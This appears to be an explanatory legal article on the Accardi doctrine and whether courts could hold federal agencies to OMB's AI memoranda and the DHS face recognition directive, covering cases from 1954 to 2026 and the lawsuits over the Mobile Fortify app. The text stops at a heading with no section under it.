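# The Accardi doctrine and whether federal agencies can be held to their own AI policies

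## The 1954 case and the later rulings on which agency rules bind

The Accardi doctrine is the rule of United States administrative law that a federal agency must follow its own binding rules until it validly changes them. It is named after *United States ex rel. Accardi v. Shaughnessy*, a 1954 U.S. Supreme Court deportation case in which the Attorney General had allegedly bypassed a procedure set by his own department's regulations. The doctrine matters for artificial intelligence because most limits on how federal agencies use AI are in memoranda, directives and internal policies rather than in statutes or regulations. These include memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that issues management instructions to agencies. Whether anyone outside the government can hold an agency to these limits depends largely on which agency rules courts have treated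 as binding.

The distinction between binding rules and guidance starts with the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 statute that governs how federal agencies make rules and decisions and how courts review them. According to the Cato Institute, an agency that wants to make a legislative rule, which has the force of law, must ordinarily give public notice, take comments, deliberate, explain itself and publish the final text in the Federal Register. Policy statements, manuals, directives and memoranda issued without those steps are guidance, and agencies usually state that guidance does not bind the public. An agency may skip the steps as long as the document is not in fact a binding rule. In February 2026 the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, held in *Apple Inc. v. Squires* that the Patent Office needed no public comment for instructions on when to decline to review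 an issued patent, in part because the instructions did not purport to bind the office's Director. An agency that wins on this ground can later use the same argument against anyone who complains that it ignored its own instructions.

### Joseph Accardi and the Attorney General's list

Joseph Accardi, an Italian born in 1909, entered the United States by train from Canada in 1932 without a visa or an immigration inspection. He never disputed that the government could deport him. Deportation proceedings began in 1947, and the next year he applied for suspension of deportation under the Immigration Act of 1917, which allowed the Attorney General to spare certain long-term residents of good moral character. Congress had given that decision to the Attorney General alone, but he had delegated it by regulation to a hearing officer, then to the Commissioner of Immigration, and then to the Board of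 Immigration Appeals, whose members he appointed and could remove at will. The regulations required the Board to exercise the discretion that the statute gave the Attorney General, and made its decision final unless the case went to him for review.

The Acting Commissioner turned Accardi down in July 1952. On October 2, while his appeal to the Board was pending, Attorney General James McGranery announced at a press conference that he planned to deport certain "unsavory characters". The Board refused Accardi's application the following April. Four days before Accardi was due to leave the country, his wife petitioned for habeas corpus, asking a court to decide whether the government could lawfully hold him. According to the petition, McGranery had drawn up a confidential list of a hundred people he wanted deported, including Accardi, and the Justice Department had circulated it to the Board.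 Accardi's side also offered to prove that the Commissioner of Immigration had told an earlier lawyer, "We can't do a thing in your case", because of the list. The trial judge dismissed the petition without a hearing, and the court of appeals upheld the dismissal.

The Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four. Justice Tom Clark wrote for the majority that the regulation had the force of law and gave the Board discretion as broad as the Attorney General's own. A person who holds discretion must use it "according to his own understanding and conscience", so while the regulation stood, the Attorney General could neither sidestep the Board nor dictate its decision. To get the result he wanted, he could lawfully have amended the regulation, or called the case up and refused it himself. Clark stressed that the Court was considering only the charge that the Board had not used its own judgment,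 and was not reviewing the merits of its decision.

Justice Robert Jackson, writing for the four dissenters, compared suspension of deportation to a pardon, an act of grace to which nobody has a legal right. He pointed out that the Board was part of the Attorney General's own office and that the Attorney General could revise any of its decisions. He saw no sense in attacking the Attorney General's decision by showing that he had "overinfluenced members of his own staff". The same objection arises whenever someone tries to enforce an internal policy. If the head of an agency may change an instruction at will, it is not obvious why a court should hold him to it in the meantime. The majority answered that he must first change it openly and accept any criticism that follows.

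Accardi got his hearing but lost. Eight witnesses testified, including McGranery and Board members, and the trial judge found that the Board had decided freely. There had been no list as such, only a "deportation program", and only one Board member had known that it covered Accardi, though another "may have known". The court of appeals thought the members must have felt the pressure unconsciously. In *Shaughnessy v. United States ex rel. Accardi* (1955), the Supreme Court declined to overturn the trial judge's finding on such speculation. Justice Hugo Black dissented, joined by Justice Felix Frankfurter. Black noted that McGranery had testified to marking Accardi for deportation as a racketeer, while the Board, with no evidence of racketeering before it, had found Accardi a person of good moral character. He also thought it bad practice to ask officials who serve at the Attorney General's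 pleasure whether the Attorney General had swayed them.

The sequel shows that the doctrine guarantees a plaintiff a lawful process but not a favorable result. Even if Accardi had proved everything, he would have won only a new hearing before the same Board, which could have refused him again, as Clark had warned in 1954. The plaintiff also has to prove the breach, and the evidence is usually in the government's files and its officials' memories.

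### Which rules the Supreme Court enforced, 1957 to 1981

The next two cases came out of the loyalty investigations of the early 1950s. Secretary of State Dean Acheson dismissed John Service, a Foreign Service officer, in December 1951. Congress had given the Secretary absolute discretion to fire people in the interests of the United States. But the State Department's regulations let him dismiss an officer on loyalty grounds only if a senior official had recommended it based on the findings of the Department's own Loyalty Security Board, and only after he had considered the complete file. The board had cleared Service. Acheson relied instead on an outside body's adverse opinion, and the record showed no attempt to go through the file. In *Service v. Dulles* (1957) the U.S. Supreme Court held that the regulations bound the Secretary and that the dismissal was invalid.

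*Vitarelli v. Seaton* (1959) went a step further because the Interior Department could have dismissed its employee William Vitarelli without giving any reason. Instead, it called him a security risk and then broke its own security regulations at the hearing. The charges were vague, the questioning strayed into his social and political opinions, and he had no chance to cross-examine an informant. The Court held that the Secretary, having chosen to dismiss Vitarelli on security grounds, had to follow the rules for such dismissals. Frankfurter, dissenting in part, endorsed that principle in a line that lawyers still quote: "He that takes the procedural sword shall perish with the sword." Vitarelli got his job back, though the Department could still dismiss him lawfully.

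All of these rules were regulations that protected an individual from an official's otherwise free discretion. *American Farm Lines v. Black Ball Freight Service* (1970) concerned rules meant to help an agency inform itself. The Interstate Commerce Commission, which then licensed truckers, had given a carrier temporary authority to haul freight for the Defense Department, although the supporting paperwork lacked some details that the Commission's rules called for. Rival carriers sued, and the Court upheld the temporary authority. It held that an agency may relax rules of this kind unless the complaining party shows substantial prejudice, meaning that the breach did real harm to its case or interests. The rivals had known enough to make their objections, so they could not show such harm. The Court excluded rules like those in *Vitarelli* and *Accardi* from this exception, so an agency may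 not waive a rule that protects individuals from unfettered discretion or one that requires an official to use independent judgment.

The Court considered agency guidance in *Morton v. Ruiz* (1974), the case that later attempts to enforce manuals and memoranda rely on. Ramon Ruiz, a member of the Papago tribe, lived a few miles off the reservation in Arizona and applied for federal assistance when a strike closed the mine where he worked. The Bureau of Indian Affairs refused him under a provision in its manual that limited the aid to people living on reservations. The Bureau had never published that restriction, though the same manual required it to publish its eligibility requirements. The Court held the refusal unlawful, reasoning that agencies must follow their own procedures where the rights of individuals are at stake, even when those procedures are "possibly more rigorous than otherwise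 would be required".

Two later decisions declined to hold agencies to their own rules. In *United States v. Caceres* (1979), a taxpayer tried to bribe an Internal Revenue Service agent who was wearing a hidden transmitter. The tax agency's manual required Justice Department approval for such monitoring, and the agents had not properly obtained it for two of the meetings. The Court still admitted the recordings, because neither the Constitution nor any statute required the approval and Caceres could not plausibly claim that he had relied on the manual when he offered the bribe. The majority also worried that agencies would stop writing protective rules for themselves if courts excluded evidence after every breach.

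*Schweiker v. Hansen* (1981) is the harder precedent for anyone who wants to enforce guidance. A Social Security employee wrongly told Ann Hansen that she did not qualify for a benefit and did not suggest that she apply in writing, although the agency's Claims Manual required staff to do so. She applied about a year later and sued for the payments she had missed. In a brief unsigned opinion, the Court ruled against her, describing the manual as a thirteen-volume handbook for internal use with no legal force. The result seems inconsistent with *Ruiz*, which also involved a benefit claimant and a breached manual. The most likely explanation is that Hansen sought money that the statute itself withheld from anyone without a written application, whereas the Bureau in *Ruiz* had used an unpublished restriction to exclude people whom Congress had meant to help.

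The Court never settled the source of an agency's duty to follow its own rules. Clark wrote in 1954 of the "due process required by the regulations", while Frankfurter in 1959 called the principle a "judicially evolved rule of administrative law". In *Caceres* the majority remarked that an agency's breach of its own regulations may well violate the APA, though Caceres had not sued under it. Thomas Merrill, in *The Accardi Principle* (2006), found that the Court had suggested three different theories of the source and left many questions about the doctrine unanswered. In his own restatement, the duty depends on whether a rule is legislative, and the APA and the Due Process Clause are the means of enforcing it. On that view, the duty would not cover most guidance.

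Under the due process theory, every breach of an agency's own regulations would violate the Constitution. The federal trial court in Washington, D.C., rejected that conclusion in *Wilkinson v. Legal Services Corp.* (1998), reasoning that without an independent constitutional violation, the claim arises under the regulation the agency broke. Most plaintiffs now bring Accardi claims through the APA and have to meet that statute's conditions for suing.

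The Supreme Court has said little about the doctrine since. Mariah Mastrodimos writes in *Self-Imposed Agency Deadlines* (2023) that the Court has "all but abandoned" the doctrine, which is meanwhile "enjoying its heyday in the lower courts". She thinks some of those courts have extended it further than the Supreme Court's precedents support.

### The parole directive and its disclaimer

In *Damus v. Nielsen* (2018), the same Washington trial court considered an internal directive that its drafters had tried to make unenforceable in court. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) issued the directive in 2009 to govern parole, meaning release from detention while an asylum case is pending, for people who had arrived in the country and shown a credible fear of persecution. Officers had to explain the parole process to detainees in a language they understood, interview them within seven days,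 decide each case on its own facts and give brief reasons for any refusal. In the tenth paragraph, ICE said the directive created no rights, "substantive or procedural, enforceable by any party against the United States".

Nine asylum seekers sued on behalf of everyone in their position at five ICE field offices. In earlier years ICE had granted parole to more than 90 percent of such applicants. Across more than 800 cases from February to September 2017, the El Paso, Philadelphia and Newark offices refused every application, Detroit refused 98 percent and Los Angeles 92 percent. The government did not explain the change and insisted that the directive remained in force. Judge James Boasberg concluded that the offices were probably not following it and ordered them to do so while the suit went on. He said he could not second-guess individual parole decisions, so the order did not free anyone.

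The government had argued that the disclaimer proved ICE never meant to bind itself. But its lawyer conceded at the hearing that the directive was binding, and Boasberg accepted the concession. He added that the doctrine "could well apply" even without it. To reach that view, he had to distinguish a 2006 ruling by the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court above him, against the reporter Judith Miller, who had resisted a subpoena by citing Justice Department guidelines on subpoenas to the press. Those guidelines carried a similar disclaimer, but Boasberg read the ruling as also depending on their purpose. They existed to guide the Department's own decisions, while the parole directive was meant, at least in part, to benefit asylum seekers, which made it closer to the rules in *Ruiz*. He also cited a federal judge in New York who had ruled in 2017, on the same directive, that an agency cannot escape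 *Accardi* just by disclaiming any binding effect.

The ruling may have limited influence on other cases. It depended on the government's concession, which government lawyers are unlikely to make again. Without that concession, the opinion offers only one trial judge's reasoning, at a preliminary stage, about how to distinguish a higher court's decision. The government was also slow to comply. In February 2020, nineteen months after the injunction, Boasberg ruled on a motion to hold the government in contempt and ordered training for the Los Angeles office and short explanations for parole refusals. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, which tracks such cases, records the motion as denied in part, while the Center for Gender & Refugee Studies, which represented the plaintiffs, records it as granted in part.

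### What courts now ask

Courts seldom hesitate to hold an agency to its published regulations. In 2025 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for a veteran named Millhouse because a Navy records board had not followed its own regulations when it refused to upgrade his discharge. When an agency departs from its guidance, judges consider whether the wording is mandatory, whether the agency intended to bind itself, whether the rule protects individuals or only organizes the agency's internal work, and whether the breach harmed the person complaining. They disagree about how much each factor matters.

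In the D.C. Circuit, an agency pronouncement becomes a binding norm "if so intended by the agency", a 1987 test that Boasberg quoted in *Damus*. Judges infer that intent from the document's substance as well as from any disclaimer, so questions of wording and intent tend to overlap. The court's most recent ruling on the subject is *Paul v. Federal Aviation Administration*, decided in February 2026. Ryan Paul, a cargo pilot, was in Vietnam, by his account with a severe sinus infection, when his airline told him to appear that same day for a random drug test in Seattle. The airline reported that he had refused the test and fired him. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wrote to him that it would take no enforcement action, but it treated the refusal as established. Under its regulations, a refusal barred him from flying until he completed a treatment program and obtained a new medical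 certificate. The FAA maintained that employers determine whether someone has refused a test and that it had nothing to review.

No statute or regulation settled the point, so the court turned to an FAA enforcement handbook whose procedures staff "must" follow unless their director ordered otherwise. In it, the FAA called employers' reports "allegations" and described the purpose of an investigation as determining whether a finding of noncompliance exists. Judge Garcia, writing for the majority, conceded that this language was "far from unambiguous" and that the handbook was almost surely not a legislative rule, but he still held the FAA to it. He reasoned that letting private airlines decide who may fly, without any government review, would raise serious constitutional doubts, and that reading the handbook to require a review avoided them. The court sent the case back, so Paul, like Accardi,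 won only a proper review of his case. Senior Judge Randolph agreed with that result but thought the majority had strained the text. He saw no constitutional problem because, in his view, Paul could have appealed to the National Transportation Safety Board.

*Paul* is good authority that an agency's internal handbook can bind it, but weaker authority for guidance in general, because the decision relied so heavily on the constitutional worry. Garcia wrote that courts enforce such documents in "limited circumstances". The D.C. Circuit has at times put the rule more broadly. In *Massachusetts Fair Share v. Law Enforcement Assistance Administration* (1985), it traced the doctrine to "fair play" and held two agencies to a memorandum of understanding between them when they tried to withdraw a grant they had conditionally approved.

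Other courts give more weight to the rule's purpose. In June 2025 the Fourth Circuit decided *Zalaya Orellana v. Bondi*. An immigration judge had found in 2019 that a Honduran man deserved relief from deportation, but she could not issue the grant because the yearly cap of 4,000 had been reached. She had retired by the time a place opened in 2023, and her successor, faced with a new felony hit-and-run charge against the man, refused the grant. The man relied on an internal memorandum that set a five-day deadline for issuing such grants. According to Casemine's *Fourth Circuit Clarifies Non-Binding Nature of EOIR OPPM 17-04*, the court held that the memorandum served administrative efficiency and gave applicants no enforceable rights. It also held that the deadline did not apply to a successor judge, and that the man could not show substantial prejudice because the government could have appealed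 a prompt grant and the charge would have surfaced during the appeal.

Courts disagree most plainly over HALLEX, Social Security's manual for hearings and appeals. Gray (2014) found that the Ninth and Third Circuits treat it as unenforceable whatever the breach, and that the Ninth will not even examine an alleged violation. The Fifth Circuit does examine alleged violations, and sends the case back to the agency if the claimant suffered prejudice. On Gray's account, a claimant in Texas could win a new decision over a breach that a court in California would not examine. Gray blames the split on unclear, decades-old Supreme Court precedent.

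## Could anyone sue to enforce the OMB memoranda on AI?

OMB's memoranda on AI apply to almost the whole executive branch, whereas a manual such as HALLEX governs one agency's staff. Many provisions in the memoranda use the word "must". Courts look for mandatory wording, but a plaintiff would have to establish much more.

### What OMB required in 2024 and what it kept in 2025

In *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a memorandum known as M-24-10, OMB director Shalanda Young set minimum practices for "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI. A system fell into these categories if its output served as a principal basis for a decision with serious effects on someone's rights, safety or access to services. Before using such a system, an agency had to write an impact assessment, test the system in realistic conditions and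 have someone outside the development team review it. Afterwards, it had to monitor the system and train the people operating it. Agencies had to comply by December 1, 2024, "or else stop using the AI until they achieve compliance".

President Trump revoked the executive order behind M-24-10 on his first day back in office. On April 3, 2025, OMB director Russell Vought (2025) rescinded the memorandum and replaced it with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. M-25-21 puts much more emphasis on adoption but keeps most of the safeguards. Agencies must still test high-impact AI before deployment, complete an impact assessment with an independent internal review, monitor the results and train operators. They must offer people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate", and publish an annual inventory of their AI uses.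 An agency's chief AI officer may waive a practice for a particular system after finding in writing that following it would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations, and the agency must publish a summary of each waiver. If a high-impact use doesn't meet the minimum practices and has no waiver, "the agency must safely discontinue use of the AI functionality".

M-24-10 required agencies to notify people when the use of AI led to an adverse decision about them, such as a denial of benefits, and to tell them how to contact the agency. It also required agencies to let people opt out in favor of a human where practicable, except in fraud, cybersecurity and criminal investigations. Vought dropped both requirements, along with those to test for disparities between demographic groups and to consult affected communities. The loss of notice matters most for litigation, because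 people who never learn that software shaped a decision cannot complain that the agency skipped its safeguards.

M-25-21 still appears to be in force as of December 2026. The White House list of OMB memoranda, which runs to June 2026, includes it and shows no replacement, and the government's personnel office treated it as controlling in August. In September the President ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", but the order didn't change existing legal definitions, as Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?*. The deadline for documenting the minimum practices has passed. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* gives it as April 15, 2026, although the 365 days OMB allowed ended on April 3.

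### Whether the memorandum binds an agency

Suppose a farmer applies to the Department of Agriculture for an emergency loan. The department's software rates her as likely to default, and the loan officer refuses her because of that rating. Nobody completed an impact assessment of the software. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when it serves as a principal basis for deciding requests for federal benefits, including loans. Unless the department granted a waiver, it has violated M-25-21.

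The Accardi doctrine, however, holds an agency to its own rules, and the Department of Agriculture did not write M-25-21. In each case from *Accardi* to *Ruiz* in which the Supreme Court enforced a rule, the department that broke the rule had issued it. Even in *Massachusetts Fair Share*, the two agencies had made the memorandum of understanding themselves. The farmer could reply that a department has no more right to ignore OMB than to ignore its own rules, but her case would be stronger if she relied on a document that the department had issued.

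OMB memorandum M-25-21 gave each agency 180 days to publish a plan to achieve consistency with the memorandum, and 270 days to update its internal policies on data, privacy and related matters. The plan would probably not help a plaintiff much. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), environmentalists relied on a land use plan in which the Bureau of Land Management had said it would monitor off-road vehicles. The Supreme Court treated the statement as a description of what the Bureau intended to do, given its budget and priorities, rather than as a binding commitment.

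An internal policy in mandatory terms would serve the farmer better, but the agency drafts it and can reserve the power to waive it. The Department of Homeland Security did this in the AI directive that took effect in September 2026. Its chief AI officer may now waive any requirement in the directive, including the bans on particular uses, according to *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026). "A rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule," Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Wilkinson. A waiver must still be consistent with government-wide policy, which includes M-25-21, but a plaintiff who relied on M-25-21 to challenge a waiver would still have to show that it is enforceable.

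Congress could have settled by statute whether anyone can sue to enforce the OMB memoranda. The usual precedent against enforcing presidential management orders is *Independent Meat Packers Association v. Butz* (8th Cir. 1975). President Ford had ordered agencies to evaluate the inflationary effects of major rules, and meat packers challenged new beef-grading standards partly on the ground that the Agriculture Department's evaluation was inadequate. The court held that the order was a "managerial tool" for the President's economic policies. Such an order has the force of law only if it rests on a statute or a delegation from Congress, and even then the plaintiffs would have had to show that the order was meant to let private parties sue.

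Executive Order 14179, which M-25-21 cites as one of its foundations, looks much like Ford's order. The Federal Register text, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), invokes only the President's general authority under the Constitution and laws. The memorandum itself has better support than the order in *Butz* because, as Vought notes, the AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to issue it.

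But Congress required fairly little in that Act. It told OMB to write a memorandum that would inform agencies' policies, recommend ways to remove barriers to AI, and identify best practices for finding and reducing discriminatory effects. Agencies then had to publish plans to achieve consistency with the memorandum. Congress did not require impact assessments or order agencies to stop using AI that lacked them. The farmer could argue that a duty to plan for consistency implies a duty to be consistent, but a court would more likely conclude that Congress had required only the planning and left the safeguards to OMB. The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 helps her even less, since its clearest command concerns inventories.

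The government would also point to a disclaimer in both memoranda that the memorandum "does not create rights or obligations for the public". It appears in a footnote mostly about what should happen if a court blocks part of the text. The executive orders behind the memoranda go further and state that they create no right enforceable against the United States. *Damus* suggests that a disclaimer does not necessarily defeat a claim when a policy exists to benefit the people it affects, and OMB did present the minimum practices as protections for the public. This argument is strongest for the chance of human review and appeal, which directly benefits the person concerned. It is weaker for an impact assessment, which also covers costs, data quality and expected savings, and so seems intended more to inform the agency. The farmer would probably lose on whether M-25-21 binds the department, unless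 the department had adopted the assessment requirement in a firmly worded policy of its own.

### Getting into court and what a win would bring

The loan applicant could sue more easily. The APA generally allows suits only over final agency action, and the refusal of her loan qualifies once she has used the department's internal appeals. She would argue that the refusal was unlawful because the department reached it by a process that its rules prohibited, so she would not need to show that the missing assessment was itself a final action.

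A suit to make the department carry out the assessment would be harder. Under *Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance*, a court can compel an agency to act only when the agency has failed to take a discrete action that the law requires. The environmentalists in that case wanted the Bureau of Land Management to do more to protect potential wilderness from off-road vehicles, and the Court thought that enforcing such a broad goal would draw judges into running the program. An impact assessment is discrete enough, since OMB listed its contents and someone must sign it, but the duty to provide "suitable" human oversight probably is not. The law must also require the action, so the farmer would again have to show that the memorandum binds the department.

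The farmer clearly has standing to challenge the refusal, because she lost a loan and a court could order a new decision. Prejudice is harder to show. The APA requires courts to consider whether an error did harm, and *American Farm Lines* would probably require her to show substantial prejudice, since an assessment mainly informs the agency. She would need some reason to think that an assessment would have changed something, for instance that the software was trained on records of much larger farms and treated her seasonal income as a warning sign. The department should have checked its data for such problems in the assessment, so without one she lacks the best evidence that the omission mattered. A sympathetic judge might count that in her favor, or might class the assessment with the protective rules in *Vitarelli*, for which the Court did not require proof of prejudice.

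If she won, the court would most likely set aside the refusal and send the application back to the department. The department could then complete the assessment and refuse her again. It could also have an officer decide the application without the software, or the chief AI officer could waive the requirement. OMB could rewrite the memorandum, as it did in 2025, subject to any legal limits on withdrawing a policy. The APA does not provide money damages.

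The result could still help her. A second officer might approve the loan, and a waiver would require the department to explain itself to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. But if the software was wrong about her, she has a better argument that does not depend on M-25-21. The APA forbids arbitrary decisions, and she could argue that the evidence in her file did not support the refusal. The missing assessment would then be evidence that the department had no good reason to trust the score.

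### A watchdog group and a missing inventory entry

Suppose the department also left the loan software out of its public inventory, and a civil liberties group sues over the omission. The group has a much stronger legal duty to rely on, because the inventory requirement does not rest on a memorandum alone. OMB's *2024 Guidance for AI Use Case Inventories* (2024) traces the annual inventory to section 7225(a) of the Advancing American AI Act. Publishing an inventory is also the kind of discrete act a court can order.

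The statute has a weakness, though, because Congress addressed the command to OMB's director, who must require each agency to prepare and publish an inventory. OMB has issued that requirement. The Department of Agriculture could argue that it owes its own duty to OMB, that it did publish an inventory, and that whether a particular tool belongs in it is a matter of judgment. The requirement also lasts only five years, ending in early 2028.

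The group's greater problem is standing. It has not lost a loan, and its only injury is a lack of information. The Supreme Court accepted such an injury in *Federal Election Commission v. Akins* (1998), in which voters wanted records that they believed campaign finance law required an organization to disclose. The D.C. Circuit was stricter in 2017 with the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which had sued a presidential commission for collecting voter data without first producing a privacy impact assessment. The court held that Congress had required those assessments to protect the individuals whose data the government collected, not to keep an organization informed. It upheld the denial of a preliminary injunction because the center had not shown standing.

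An inventory is closer to the records in *Akins*, because much of its purpose is to be made public. The group would still have to persuade a court that Congress wanted to inform the public and not only to help agencies share tools. It might have a stronger case if it found a member whom the software had affected, but that member would need to know about the software, and the inventory is one of the few places to find out. If the group won, it would get full relief, because the department would have to publish the entry unless it could show that the information was protected.

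### How classification controls the duties

Both examples assume that the software is high-impact, but the agency itself decides whether it is. Under M-24-10, only the chief AI officer could decide that a system in a presumed category fell outside the definition, and the officer had to report each decision to OMB within 30 days. Under M-25-21, any "appropriate agency official" can do so by notifying the chief AI officer in writing, and OMB sees the document only if it asks.

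Whether an AI use is high-impact, and so subject to the minimum practices, depends almost entirely on whether the AI's output is "a principal basis" for the decision. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) interpreted that phrase for federal hiring in August 2026. OMB presumes that AI used in pre-employment screening is high-impact. But OPM Director Scott Kupor (2026), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, advised that résumé screening software generally falls outside the definition if an official independently reviews the application and bases the decision on that review. The minimum practices then do not apply. OPM's chief information officer explained that agencies had been "overly cautious".

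Kupor did set a condition. If officials merely approve what the software produced, without checking the underlying record, its output remains a principal basis for the decision whatever the paperwork shows, and the agency must apply the minimum practices. But the agency also writes the record that would reveal this. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology raised a related objection in Alder (2026), *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*, pointing out that a tool's summaries and recommendations can weigh heavily on a hiring decision without triggering any safeguards, and that a number of agencies had used similar reasoning in their latest inventories. Those inventories list 3,611 AI uses at 56 agencies, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026), and FedScoop found that agencies varied substantially in how many uses they disclosed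 as high-impact.

The Department of Agriculture could therefore answer the farmer by claiming that its loan officer had considered the whole file and used the score as only one input. If a court accepted that, the department would have had no duty to assess the software and would have broken no rule. Her best reply would be to ask for the written determination. Without one, the presumption stands, and courts are wary of explanations that an agency first offers after someone has sued. A rejected job applicant can also invoke veterans' preference, disability law and the published regulation on validating hiring criteria, which Kupor reminded agencies apply whether or not a tool is high-impact. Because these requirements come from statutes and regulations, the applicant doesn't first have to prove that a memorandum is binding.

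### Inspectors general and auditors

Government officials can review an agency's compliance without meeting the conditions for a lawsuit. In September 2026, the inspector general of the Small Business Administration (SBA) published a review of the agency's progress on OMB's AI requirements. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the agency had not convened its AI governance board, finished an AI strategy or set up a process for identifying high-impact uses. Its inventory also omitted a pilot it was running to detect fraud in pandemic loans. Managers told the inspector general that the pilot was not high-impact, although the model might flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed, with good reason, because OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses includes detecting fraudulent use of government services. M-25-21 exempts small pilots from the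 minimum practices only if the chief AI officer certifies them.

A borrower might never have learned that the model had flagged their loan, but the inspector general could question managers without an injured plaintiff. The SBA agreed to all six recommendations, which covered the board, the strategy, internal policies, generative AI, the inventory and the classification process. None of them told the agency to stop the pilot. An inspector general can recommend and publicize but cannot order an agency to comply, and the SBA has been slow to respond to criticism before. MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns* describes a finding by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that the agency published no inventory from 2021 through 2024. The SBA published its first inventory in March 2026.

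Inspectors general are also easier to remove than their role suggests. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed the SBA's inspector general and more than a dozen others without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. In September 2025, a federal judge held that the dismissals were unlawful but declined to reinstate the officials who had sued, partly because the President could give the notice and dismiss them again.

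## The Homeland Security face recognition directive and the suits that followed

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) wrote its own face recognition policy, Directive 026-11, in 2023. The directive is a better candidate for the Accardi doctrine than M-25-21 because anyone suing DHS over a breach would not have to explain why it is bound by another agency's memorandum. But the directive disappeared from the department's website in February 2025, and the plaintiffs in two lawsuits filed in 2026 treat it as withdrawn.

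### What the directive required and how it disappeared

DHS issued the directive on September 11, 2023. It covered every use of face recognition in the department, including by ICE and Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the parent agency of the Border Patrol. According to the State of Illinois and City of Chicago's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the directive required DHS to test the technology thoroughly for unintended bias, following national standards. U.S. citizens could opt out of uses outside law enforcement unless some other authority required those uses. Officers could not take law enforcement or civil enforcement action based solely on a match. The department's privacy office, civil rights office and chief information officer had to review every new and existing use.

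The *Complaint* that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) filed in July 2026 quotes another provision. In that provision, the department said that it "does not use" the technology to target anyone solely for exercising constitutional rights or to carry out wide-scale monitoring.

Neither complaint identifies an order withdrawing the directive. EPIC used the Internet Archive's copies of the page to date the withdrawal to between February 14 and 19, 2025, while Illinois and Chicago put it on or before February 14. The directive's old address now returns a "page not found" message, but DHS left its 2016 privacy policy for mobile apps online with a label warning that it was archived and might be out of date. Staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, reported that DHS would not say whether the directive still applied.

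A missing web page is weak evidence, because an agency can take a document down and go on following it. EPIC also argues that the agents' repeated use of face recognition around protests shows that DHS no longer treats the directive as operative. But the agents could also be ignoring a directive that remains in force.

### Mobile Fortify

The conduct in question largely involves Mobile Fortify, a phone app that CBP developed. Agents use it to scan a person's face or fingerprints and compare them with government databases, including border-crossing photographs and immigration records. Much of the public account of the app comes from allegations in the two lawsuits. Illinois and Chicago allege that DHS launched it around June 2025, had used it in the field more than 100,000 times by January 2026, and keeps every photograph and fingerprint for 15 years, including those of citizens. EPIC also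 gives the 100,000 figure, but it cites the Illinois complaint, so this is not independent confirmation.

CBP had followed stricter rules at airports and other ports of entry, where citizens could decline to be photographed and CBP kept the pictures of those who agreed only until it had confirmed who they were. Agents using Mobile Fortify allegedly offer no such choice. In a February 2025 privacy analysis, which the State of Illinois and City of Chicago quote, DHS reasoned that agents don't know a person's citizenship when they first meet, and allowed them to use the app on people they encounter "regardless of citizenship or immigration status". The directive disappeared the same month. EPIC alleges that its withdrawal enabled the surveillance that followed, though the timing alone does not prove it.

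The Illinois complaint includes Jesus Gutierrez, a citizen whom two agents stopped as he walked home from a Chicago gym without identification. The agents allegedly handcuffed him in their car, scanned his face with the app, and only then accepted that he was a citizen. In nearby Aurora, masked Border Patrol agents stopped two teenage boys on bicycles, one of whom said he was 16 and a citizen. An agent asked a colleague, "Can you do facial?", and the colleague pointed a phone at the boy's face.

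### Illinois v. DHS

Illinois and Chicago sued DHS, ICE and CBP in federal court in Chicago on January 12, 2026, over Operation Midway Blitz, an immigration enforcement campaign that began in September 2025. They challenged seven alleged policies, including the scanning of faces and fingerprints.

Two counts of the complaint deal with scanning. In one, the State of Illinois and City of Chicago argue that DHS has exceeded its powers, because Congress authorized it to collect biometric data at the border and, elsewhere, only from noncitizens already in removal proceedings. In the other, they argue that DHS acted arbitrarily because it did not adequately explain why it abandoned its earlier practice, under which CBP did limited scanning at ports of entry and ICE scanned people in removal proceedings. They describe Directive 026-11 and its withdrawal in the factual background, but neither count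 relies on the directive or mentions *Accardi*.

Elsewhere in the complaint, the state and city do try to hold agents to written rules. They allege that agents fired tear gas without the warnings that Border Patrol policy requires, and that agents hid or swapped license plates in breach of published regulations on government vehicles. But the tear gas count asks the court to find a violation of a DHS regulation and the Fourth Amendment, and cites the internal policy only as background. This is sensible because it spares the state and city from having to prove that the policy is binding. It also helps explain why courts are so rarely asked directly whether internal AI policies are enforceable.

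The government moved to dismiss the case in March, arguing that the court lacked jurisdiction and that the plaintiffs had no valid claim, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *State of Illinois v. Department of Homeland Security*. Judge Sara Ellis granted the motion on November 30, 2026, for lack of standing, according to a Chicago Sun-Times report quoted by Miller (2026) in *Isabel’s afternoon roundup*. Ellis found that any future misconduct was speculative because many of the agents had left Illinois before the suit was filed. She added that she "does not condone" what the administration had done. The plaintiffs may refile by February 1, and she urged them to challenge only policies in which they have a direct interest and which agents are actively enforcing when they file.

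A dismissal for lack of standing does not decide whether the scanning is lawful. If Illinois and Chicago bring the claim again, they will need evidence that agents are currently scanning people in the state and that the scanning harms the state and city as governments. Someone whom agents have scanned, such as Gutierrez, could show a more direct injury, but to get an order against future scans he would still need to show a risk of being scanned again.

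### EPIC v. Mullin

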